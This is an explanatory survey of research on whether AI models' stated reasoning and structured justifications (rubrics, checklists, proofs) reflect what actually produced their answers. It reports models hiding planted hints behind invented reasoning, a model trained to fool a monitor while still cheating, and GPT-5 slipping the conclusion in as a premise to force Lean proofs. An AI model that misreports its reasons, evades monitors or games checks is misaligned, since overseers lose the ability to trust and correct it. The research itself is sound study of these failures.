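Marchal and colleagues' proposals for provenance would make track records easier to use. A record of 940 correct answers belongs to a particular version of a system, so a hospital has to know which version produced today's dose to know whether that record applies. Under the proposals, each agent would carry a cryptographic credential identifying its developer, model version and main training data. When one agent answered another, a log would record the answering agent's sources and how it weighted them.

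They acknowledge that logs that trace who made what could be used for surveillance, and that long explanations take effort to read. The audit trail also has to be faithful, and they doubt that the reasoning current models write out is faithful.

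## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer

Marchal and colleagues are among the researchers who doubt that current models write out their real reasoning, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Those who think it matters little can point out that a proof that passes Lean is right however the model reached it, and so is a dose that agrees with the lab record and the label.

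The other side replies that readers often can't check everything that matters. Suppose an AI system advises against an operation and lists six findings from a patient's 400-page file. The surgeon can confirm that the file contains all six. But the system may have left out findings that favour the operation, or its advice may have depended on something it didn't list, such as the patient's postcode. Anyone who wants to predict its advice for the next patient also has to know what produced this answer.

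Most of the evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, though researchers have run similar tests on rubrics and checklists.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to explain an answer faithfully. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

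- Causal relevance: each stated step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated steps. Suppose someone adds a false hint to the question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The stated steps then weren't the real basis for the answer.
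- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause, though it needn't describe every internal calculation.
- Soundness, in their sense: the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning.

The system that halved the dose because the patient was 84, but cited the kidney result as its reason, fails the first three conditions and meets the fourth.

Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers assume that a chain of thought is faithful. They collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them from excerpts. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37).

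The figures for single fields are shaky. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. The overall figure changed less, from 244 to 217. The newest papers in the sample date from June 2025, so researchers may have become more careful since then.

### Hint tests

The most common test of faithfulness uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention the hint.

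Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with a subtler hint. They arranged the answer options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever option the models had picked.

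In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried more obvious hints on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The hints included answers attributed to a professor, answers placed in fake metadata, and messages saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

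Anthropic also tried to improve these rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems that would require it to rely on its reasoning. The rates rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often included an invented argument for the wrong answer.

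In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was the user's own opinion.

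Small differences between such figures mean little, because the figures depend on what counts as a mention. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the mention, but they may just be leaving out most of their reasoning to keep the answer short. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

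### Whether hint tests overstate the problem

One complaint about these tests is that newer models often ignore the hints, which leaves little to measure. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many kinds of hint more than 85% of the time. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Claude Opus 4. The few answers that follow a hint may also be unusual in other ways. Still, the open models Young tested followed thousands of hints, and the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested changed some answers to match a user's suggestion.

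Another complaint is that a chain of thought can leave out a hint without giving a false account. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), generated many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, the rate came close to 90% with 16 chains for a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the two other models. They conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is consistent with the explanations being incomplete.

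That describes the model fairly but doesn't help the reader much. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. A doctor normally gets one chain, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

An incomplete account can also be as misleading as a false one. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and a reader would have taken its intermediate value of 0.8 for the result of a calculation. An analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer.

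### Removing and corrupting steps

Other tests change the reasoning text. If researchers delete or alter a step and the answer stays the same, the step may not have affected it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 frontier models. On 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model diagnoses cholesterol embolisation syndrome eight steps after noting that the patient has a raised count of a certain white blood cell, and deleting a step like that one would almost never change the answer.

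They sort the results into three groups:

- Genuine reasoning: writing out steps improves accuracy, and individual steps matter.
- Scaffolding: writing out steps improves accuracy, but the model can do without any one of them. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.
- Decoration: the steps neither improve accuracy nor affect the answer.

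The evidence doesn't fully support these labels. In the medical example, the final step names the diagnosis, so a model that rereads the text without the blood count can still copy it. The count may well have led to that diagnosis when the model first wrote the text. The best score is also doubtful. On reviews that are either positive or negative, one sentence of o4-mini's reasoning was enough to recover its answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. o4-mini probably often gave no usable answer to the edited text, in which case its score for genuine reasoning partly measures that failure.

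Models can also reach an answer by several routes at once. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model might calculate the square root of 144, recall it, or recognise it from similar problems. If researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from the chain of thought, another route can still supply 12. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size with ordinary addition, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described only adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A chain of thought describes a single route, so it will often be incomplete even when the model did take every step described.

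### When the steps matter

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and put an error into one step of its reasoning. They avoided the copying problem by deleting everything after the error and making the model continue from there. The model could carry the error into a wrong answer, correct it, or continue as if it weren't there. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model.

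| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on the written steps. The last column is the most reliable, because two people who classified 500 of the cases by hand agreed every time on whether the model had carried the error into its answer. The split between ignoring and correcting the error depended heavily on the instructions to the language model that classified the results.

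The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because its errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the errors in the other rows were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the error types. False statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the type of error accounted for 0.8%.

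This makes sense if models use written reasoning the way people use scratch paper. Someone who can do a sum in their head won't be misled by a slip in their notes. Much of what a small model finds hard may be easy for a frontier model, which would fit the result for Claude Opus on medical questions. This is also a problem for anyone who wants explanations of routine decisions such as the 50 mg dose, because a strong model can make them with almost no written reasoning.

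A model can score low because it read its text and corrected the errors there, rather than because it ignored the text. A small model with reasoning training carried errors into its answers less often than the others, and under the main classification it corrected more of them. A high score shows that the text influenced the answer, but the explanation may still be incomplete because something outside the text may have influenced the answer too.

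Changing the text may also exaggerate its role. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared this method with changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their questions were chains of two to six lookups among invented words, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. For each step, they ran the model on a version of the facts where that step led to a different word. They then copied the activations from where the model wrote that word into the same place in the original run. They counted the step as a real cause if the final answer changed to the one the new word implied.

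For Qwen3-4B, editing the word through the model's activations changed the answer in 76.9% of cases, while editing it in the text changed the answer in 88.2%. The gap was largest, at 20 points, on the easiest questions. Some of the gap may come from the activation method, since even using it to change the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

Difficulty had a different effect in this experiment. As the chains grew longer, the share of steps that counted as causes stayed roughly level for Qwen3-4B, but for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. Apparently, a task can be so hard that a model's written steps stop guiding it. However, the weaker model completed fewer than half of the questions correctly in the required format, so its result comes from a selected subset of questions. Both September studies used small models, and neither establishes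 how frontier models behave on problems that are hard for them.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Hint tests cover only causes that researchers planted, and in ordinary use nobody knows the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a program that looks for it. They judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model would do with a different prompt. The program works in four steps:

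1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. This second model edits the prompt in various ways, typically 10 to 15, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model rates how well the results support the proposed explanation.

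In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled the model, since the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses when the program renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

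In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict such results. A predictor model saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some runs it could also use one of three tools:

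- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

The table gives results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

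| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, better prompts and a second target model made no difference.

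The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the link for only three of the 479 edits that mattered. Some outputs were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch because the prompt used that name as a default value elsewhere. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

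The same kinds of tool have helped researchers study models they had trained to hide something. In those models, the hidden material often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. An ordinary word in the prompt doesn't stand out in this way when it is the cause of an answer.

The negative result applies only to predictors that could read activations but not change them. Changing them was ruled out because it would have come close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't count against methods like the one Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used. People want these tools mainly for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without writing that it had. The result isn't direct evidence about these harder cases, but Karvonen and colleagues take it as a bad sign for them, which seems reasonable.

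Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on roughly 40,000 examples each. In each example, the model was given one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. After training, both models did much better on new conversations, including some from a different source, and on hint tests, which the training hadn't covered.

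One hint test used posts about personal disputes in which the user gave an opinion on who was at fault. Before training, the smaller model always answered that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model always answered before training that its verdict would stay the same. After training, it still gave that answer in 89% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, but it never wrongly answered that its verdict would change.

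These gains don't show that the models can observe their own reasoning. A different model, trained on the same examples, predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on new conversations without any such training. The models seem to have learned how the first model tends to behave, as an outside observer could.

Results were mixed for explanations in words, which are what readers usually want. Training on written explanations raised the larger model's accuracy at identifying a hint's influence from 59% to 68%, but didn't help the smaller model. For other behaviours, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

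A hospital can use the basic method without training anything. It could give the dosing system the same file with the patient's age changed from 84 to 54, then restore the age and change the eGFR from 38 to 90. If the dose changes with the age but not with the eGFR, the stated reason is not the real one. The hospital should run each version several times, because the system's answers vary from run to run. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at $1 to $2, not counting running the model under study.

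### Informative without being complete

In response to the hint tests, METR argues that reasoning text can be useful even if it leaves out some causes of the answer. It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, but a hint that takes work to decode should leave traces in the text.

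METR tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, using difficult mathematics questions with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied clues, some of them complicated; in one, the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that now answered correctly must have used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out the steps, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it was decoded.

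Whether a model mentions a hint seems to depend on whether it needs to write in order to use it. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, because the hints there were easy even though the questions were hard.

METR's standard is also more lenient. In one of its invented examples, a model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream and then works through it correctly. This passes because the text shows the steps, even though the claim about the dream is false. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models often failed even with complex clues.

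For monitoring, the lenient standard may be enough. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model that answered had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that didn't use a clue. If one answer in a hundred relied on a clue, only about a fifth of o3's flags would be right, but they would still be useful if someone could follow them up.

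However, the experiment made detection fairly easy. When a model struggles with a hard problem and then suddenly produces the right number, a reader can see the gap in its reasoning. "The eGFR is 38, so the dose is 50 mg" would show no gap even if the model had based the dose on the patient's age. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The results did hold up when METR asked models to disguise their reasoning.

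Developers can also accidentally weaken the link between the reasons a model gives and the ones that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing.

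### Which claims need faithful reasons

Barez and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask models for faithful reasons, even though people also invent reasons after the fact. One of their arguments is that in critical matters others can test what people say against documents, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. This is a good argument, but it also implies that faithfulness matters less where documents settle the claim. A proof in Lean can be checked without a faithful account of how it was found, and so can a dose that follows from a lab result and a label.

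Faithfulness matters more when a conclusion depends on selecting and weighing evidence, as in the advice against the operation. The surgeon can confirm all six findings and still be misled, because the system may have left out something important. Faithfulness also matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the system on thousands of future patients, since the hospital can't tell from a good reason for one answer how the system will reach the next.

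Some claims are about the system's own reasons. Suppose a patient asks whether their age affected the recommendation, and the system says no. If age did affect it, the answer is both unfaithful and false. The lab record and the label can't settle whether age had an effect, but running the system again with a different age can provide evidence.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions too, but rarely. They conclude that chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A doctor who reads "since the patient is 84, halve the dose" has good reason to question the recommendation. If the reasoning never mentions age, that is only weak evidence that age did not affect the answer.

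## Whether a structured justification is more faithful than free text

In free text, a model can easily leave out whatever decided its answer. A form with fixed fields might make this harder, and many developers now have a model fill in a rubric, a checklist or a database query before it answers. A teacher or doctor can then correct an entry and expect the answer to change, but this works only if the model derives its answer from what it filled in.

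Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure. In one task, the grade is the number of rubric items marked true. Every edit to the structure therefore implies exactly one correct new answer, whereas edits to prose rarely have such a clear consequence.

### One flipped rubric entry

In one test, the model Qwen-3 8B graded a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. It marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7.

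The researchers then changed one item, on whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from true to false. They replaced the model's rubric with the edited one and had the model continue from there, leaving the question and the student's answer unchanged. The edited rubric had six true items, and the model gave a 6. If the model had repeated its original grade of 7, the grade would have come from something other than the rubric.

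Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

- Agreement before the edit is the share of cases where the model's answer is the one its own structure implies.
- Agreement before and after is the share of cases where that holds and the model's new answer is also the one the edited structure implies.

A model can score well on the first measure without using the structure. It might decide the student's answer is worth a 7 and separately tick seven boxes. The second measure detects this, because the model would still answer 7 after the edit.

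The table shows averages for the 12 models they tested, and the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | Structure | All models, before | All models, before and after | Largest model, before | Largest model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | rubric | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Judge a claim from evidence | checklist of yes/no questions | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
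| Judge a claim about a table | query | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Predict a program's output | trace of the variables' values | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points between the measures on every task except the one with tables. Those averages seem to leave out the largest model, and including it makes two of the three gaps slightly larger. The small gap on tables isn't reassuring, because the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time to begin with.

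The largest model's drop from 74% to 16% on code probably reflects its skill at reading code. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should contain a 4 and the output should be 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that can read the code may still answer 8. That answer is correct for the program, but it doesn't depend on the trace. Similarly, Jia and Mu found that errors in free-text steps mattered less on questions that were easy for the model. Rubrics are different because the grade depends on counting the items, and the strongest models lost only about 6 to 13 points on them.

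Such edits may make models look less reliant on their reasoning than they are. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten changes to a model's free-text reasoning had almost no effect on its decisions, while replacement sentences generated by the model itself sometimes had very large effects. A model may likewise ignore a false rubric entry beside a good student answer because the entry looks like a mistake.

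### Getting models to follow the structure

Somov and colleagues corrupted a model's structure when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong. Models generally followed the corruptions more often than the corrections, especially on rubrics and tables, which is a problem for a doctor who wants to fix a mistake in a checklist. However, the researchers could make corrections only where the model had already gone wrong, and those were probably the harder cases. A correction could also change several entries at once. The direction of the edit may therefore explain less of the difference than it seems to.

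They also tried three ways of making models follow the structure. The first was stronger instructions, the most extreme of which told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On the evidence checklists, this raised agreement before and after from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B, but lowered it from 31% to 21% for Qwen-3 8B and from 10% to 1% for the largest model.

Another was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that follows the edited structure and one that sticks to the original answer. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised agreement both before and after the edit from 52% to 73% on rubrics. On the evidence checklists, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but agreement both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. Anyone who looked only at unedited cases would have thought the model had learned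 to rely on its checklist.

The most effective change was to have the model pass its structure to a program that computed the answer. In most of the combinations of model and task that Somov and colleagues tried, this reduced the gap between the two measures to less than three points. Some small models had trouble passing the structure correctly, and one still had a gap of 26 points on rubrics. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule. That may be so, but the improvement was also nearly guaranteed, because once a program computes the answer, a model can ignore an edit only by passing the program something other than the edited structure.

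Using the program also made the answers less accurate on three of the four tasks. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on evidence checklists and from 40% to 30% on code. Failed hand-offs may explain part of the drop. The models' structures were also often wrong, and a model sometimes gets the right answer when it doesn't follow a wrong structure. Writing the structure could itself lower accuracy. On the evidence task, 11 of the models averaged 82% without a checklist and about 61% with one.

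Running a structured justification helps a great deal when the model has written it well. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model write its reasoning as code for 40 kinds of algorithmic problem. Accuracy was only 0.15 points higher than with ordinary prose when the model worked through the code itself, but 31.6 points higher when a computer ran the code. Although the study measured accuracy rather than faithfulness, it also suggests that changing the format does little by itself.

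### From model to object, and from object to verdict

A structured justification involves two separate steps. A model produces a structured object, and then something derives a verdict from it. If a program derives the verdict, the object causes the verdict, and anyone can confirm this by changing an entry and running the program again. Ren's EG-VAR and the argument formulas of Freedman and colleagues have this property. But this doesn't show why the model proposed that object. *Logic-LM* (2023), an early system that translated problems into logic for a solver, guaranteed faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

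Suppose the hospital's system fills in a checklist and a program sets the dose from it. The kidney result on the checklist then determines the dose, but the system may have looked for that result only because the patient is 84. The hospital could test this by changing the age in the patient's file and seeing whether the checklist changes.

The risk is greater when the model chooses what goes into the object. The system that advised against an operation listed six findings. A program could count six findings against operating and none in favour, and return "don't operate". If the patient's file also contains eight findings in favour, that verdict is misleading, even though every entry is true and the program has made no mistake. This selective omission violates the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues, and editing the six entries won't reveal it.

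A fixed form limits what a model can leave out. In the chemistry task, the researchers supplied the rubric, so the model could mark an item wrongly but couldn't drop it. A hospital could similarly require an entry for every standard reason to operate. But the people who write the form can also omit something.

### Tests on newer models

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models, all with publicly available weights, and switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. Closed models are hard to test this way. Han, Lee and Do (2026) explain in *RFEval* that closed models' interfaces often check that nobody has altered the reasoning text. If researchers paste the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the model often takes it for something the user wrote.

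Han and colleagues tested free-text reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and classified 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the position in the answer differed from the one in the reasoning, with no explanation for the change. This result and that of Somov and colleagues don't show whether free text or structure is more faithful, because the two studies used very different measures and neither ran the same test on both formats.

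Some of the same researchers then tried building the structure into training. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can run, and then to state an answer. On three sets of problems, agreement before and after an edit averaged between 40% and 52%, compared with between 2% and 29% when the models had only examples in the prompt.

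On a fourth set, agreement before and after was zero for every model. This set used well-known school mathematics problems with the arithmetic symbols redefined. For example, "+" might mean twice the first number plus the second, so 3 + 4 would be 10. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result under the new rules 44% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases it stated the correct answer to the original problem, which it had apparently memorised. The model had often written a correct justification and then given an answer that didn't follow from it, so taking the answer from the graph would have been much more accurate.

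Newer reasoning models are very good at applying an explicit rule. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave models the scores of two responses on several criteria. A response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and the model had to decline to choose if each response was better on something. Six open models with reasoning switched off wrongly picked a winner in 9% to 81% of such conflicts. Three open models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. These models saw only the scores, though, so they had no other way to reach an answer, unlike the models reading code.

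GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, also had to score real responses itself. On conflicts where four human raters had agreed about every criterion, it still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. Each of those verdicts followed correctly from the model's own scores, so the disagreement with the raters came entirely from the scores. Good reasoning had fixed how the model derived a verdict from its scores, but not how it scored the responses.

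Pan and colleagues also tested rubrics that don't specify how to weigh the criteria. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends one way. If options and cost carry 70% of the weight, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If choosing one option and being brief carry 70%, the second wins by the same margin. Because the rubric doesn't specify the weights, any verdict needs a further premise about them. In 400 trials with conflicts like this, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those it didn't state that premise.

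A reader can't always work out such a premise from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work that looked for a formula connecting models' rubric scores to their overall verdicts. The best formula explained 74% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

### What an omission does to each kind of object

Leaving one objection out of an argument graph can reverse the verdict. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a simple rule in which an argument's final strength is its initial strength, plus its supporters' strengths, minus its attackers' strengths.

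Suppose the claim that the patient should get 50 mg starts at 0.5. The lab result and the label together support it with strength 0.3, and an unanswered objection that the blood test is out of date attacks it with strength 0.4. The claim ends at 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. If the model leaves out the objection, the program correctly computes 0.8 from the graph it receives. Leaving out a reply to an objection lowers the score instead, because the answered objection then counts in full.

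A user can repair the graph by adding the missing objection, but only if they know about it, and they have little reason to look for one when the claim scores 0.8. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) points out that the repair also covers only one case. The model may leave the same objection out of the next patient's graph.

Proofs are less vulnerable to omissions. The checker rejects a proof that lacks a premise it needs, and if the premises are all true and the steps are valid, no further fact can make the conclusion false. An omission can still lead to a false conclusion by making a premise false. If a model drops the allergy exception from the sitagliptin rule, for example, Lean will accept a proof that an allergic patient should get the drug. Leaving out a whole premise also matters when a system reports that a claim can't be settled,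 because the missing premise might have settled it.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for errors that make a proof succeed when it shouldn't. The researchers gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English to translate into Lean and prove. Such errors were rare when a model did both in one pass. Even when told which answer to prove, a model usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof.

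The researchers then had each model translate the premises first and told it to keep them fixed during the proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these additions were the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the file before and after the proof reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises afterwards, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, which this comparison can't reveal because the error is in both versions. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it chose that interpretation anyway. Errors like this may be more common than the study found, because Kim and colleagues relied partly on a language model to find them, and it missed at least one.

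Citations offer the least protection, because no rule computes a sentence from the passages it cites. Khan and Bhuyan found that the cited passages may not be the ones the model used. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, describes reports that cite a real authority but leave out a condition that limits it. A medical system could likewise cite the dosing section of the sitagliptin label for the 50 mg dose without mentioning the section that rules the drug out for some patients.

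An answer that cites three studies in favour of a treatment and omits five that found no benefit would score 100% on both citation precision and recall, because these metrics cover only the sentences the model wrote and the passages it cited. A reader who opens all three links will find that each supports the claim, and will discover the other five studies only by repeating the search.

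## What checking costs and whether people do it

A justification is of little use if readers have to redo the AI system's work to check it. A pharmacist, for example, should be able to confirm a dose in a minute. For some claims, there are good mathematical reasons to expect checking to be much easier than finding the answer. It is less certain that people will check.

### Slow to find, quick to check

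Suppose a hospital has to schedule 20 operations over three days, and 40 pairs of them can't take place on the same day because both need the same machine. Each operation could go on any of the three days, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible timetables. A program that tried them in turn might go through billions. Someone who receives a finished timetable only has to confirm that each of the 40 pairs is split between two days. With 200 operations and 400 pairs, the number of possible timetables has 96 digits, but the check takes 400 steps.

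Computer scientists call this problem graph 3-colouring. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly. Good programs don't try every timetable, and they can handle 20 operations quickly. But every known method becomes impractically slow on some large cases.

The saving may apply to only one of the two answers. If no three-day timetable works, no known type of certificate for this is always short. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a similar imbalance with mazes, where a proposed route that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is no other way out.

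With two days, both answers have short certificates. A program can put one operation on Monday, everything that clashes with it on Tuesday, everything that clashes with those on Monday, and so on, starting again with any operations it hasn't reached. If this puts two clashing operations on the same day, the program can trace its steps back to find a ring with an odd number of operations, say five, in which each clashes with the next. The days would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number, so a checker can confirm that no timetable exists by looking up those five clashes.

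A program that outputs a proof with every result is called a certifying algorithm. This one saves little time because the two-day problem is easy anyway, but the hospital doesn't have to trust the scheduling program to be free of bugs.

Argument graphs include both easy and hard cases for a checker. The grounded set is quick to compute, so a checker can redo the calculation. Each round adds at least one argument until nothing changes, so a dispute with 40 arguments takes about 40 rounds at most. To show that a claim belongs to at least one preferred set, someone can supply an admissible set that contains it, and that set is also quick to check.

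Showing that a claim belongs to every preferred set is much harder. If the 40 arguments form 20 separate pairs, and the two arguments in each pair attack each other like the conflicting blood tests, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, preferred sets. A program can handle separate pairs one at a time, but conflicts can also be linked across pairs. No known certificate for this is always short, and complexity theorists don't expect one to exist. A hospital that chose this rule could get verdicts that take as long to check as to compute.

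### Succinct cryptographic proofs

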